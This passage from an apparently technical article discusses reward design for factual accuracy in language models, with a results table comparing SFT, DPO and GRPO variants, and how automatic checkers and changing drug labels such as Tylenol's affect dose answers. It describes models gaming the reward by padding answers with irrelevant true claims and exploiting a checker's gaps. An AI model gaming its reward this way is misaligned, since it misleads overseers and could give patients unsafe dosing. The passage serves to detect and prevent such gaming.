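$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and overall quality count. The first term alone discourages very short answers, because an answer with one supported claim and no others scores 0.5, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

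The table gives averages over six sets of general questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
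| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

SFT made the answers more accurate, partly by making them less informative, and they contained a quarter fewer supported claims. DPO on pairs of similar length avoided that loss, but GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the original model's answers by a wide margin. Rewarding both accuracy and detail produced the highest scores on those two measures but the lowest on GPT-4o's preference, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the judge's preference to the accuracy reward fixed most of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

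Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for testing, with different judge models. This gives some protection against a model that has learned to score well on one particular checker. But both versions work in the same way and could make the same errors, and no humans checked the answers.

Gaps in a checker matter more for doses than for general facts. If a checker looked only at the daily total, training could make excessive single doses more common. One of the detectors used for patient summaries had a similar problem and missed changed numbers.

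For drug questions, developers can limit both problems by listing the facts that each answer must contain. An answer about the maximum dose of Tylenol Extra Strength would need the single dose, the interval between doses and the 24-hour limit, and a missing fact would count as an error. Pharmacists should also grade a sample of answers kept out of training. If the automatic score keeps rising while the pharmacists' grades level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting the checker, and training should stop.

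### When the label changes

A correct preference pair can become wrong after training. Tylenol warns on its website that its product information may differ from a customer's packaging. In 2026 it was taking orders for a new product, Tylenol with Naproxen, which contains 325 mg of paracetamol and 110 mg of naproxen sodium per tablet and lasts 12 hours. A model that had learned to answer any Tylenol question with "2 caplets every 6 hours" could give dangerous advice about the new tablets.

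Preferences learned through DPO don't update when a drug label changes. If the manufacturer lowered the daily limit from six caplets to five, a model trained closed-book would go on favouring six until someone retrained it. Putting the label in the prompt during training reduces this risk, because the model can learn to find the limit instead of memorising it. Developers should record the label version behind each pair so that they can find and rebuild the affected pairs after a change.

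Developers can test for memorised doses before any real label changes by editing the Tylenol label in a test prompt so that the limit is five caplets, then asking the model for the maximum daily dose. A model that relies on the supplied label will answer five. One that still answers six is repeating a dose from its training data and will probably miss a real label change too.
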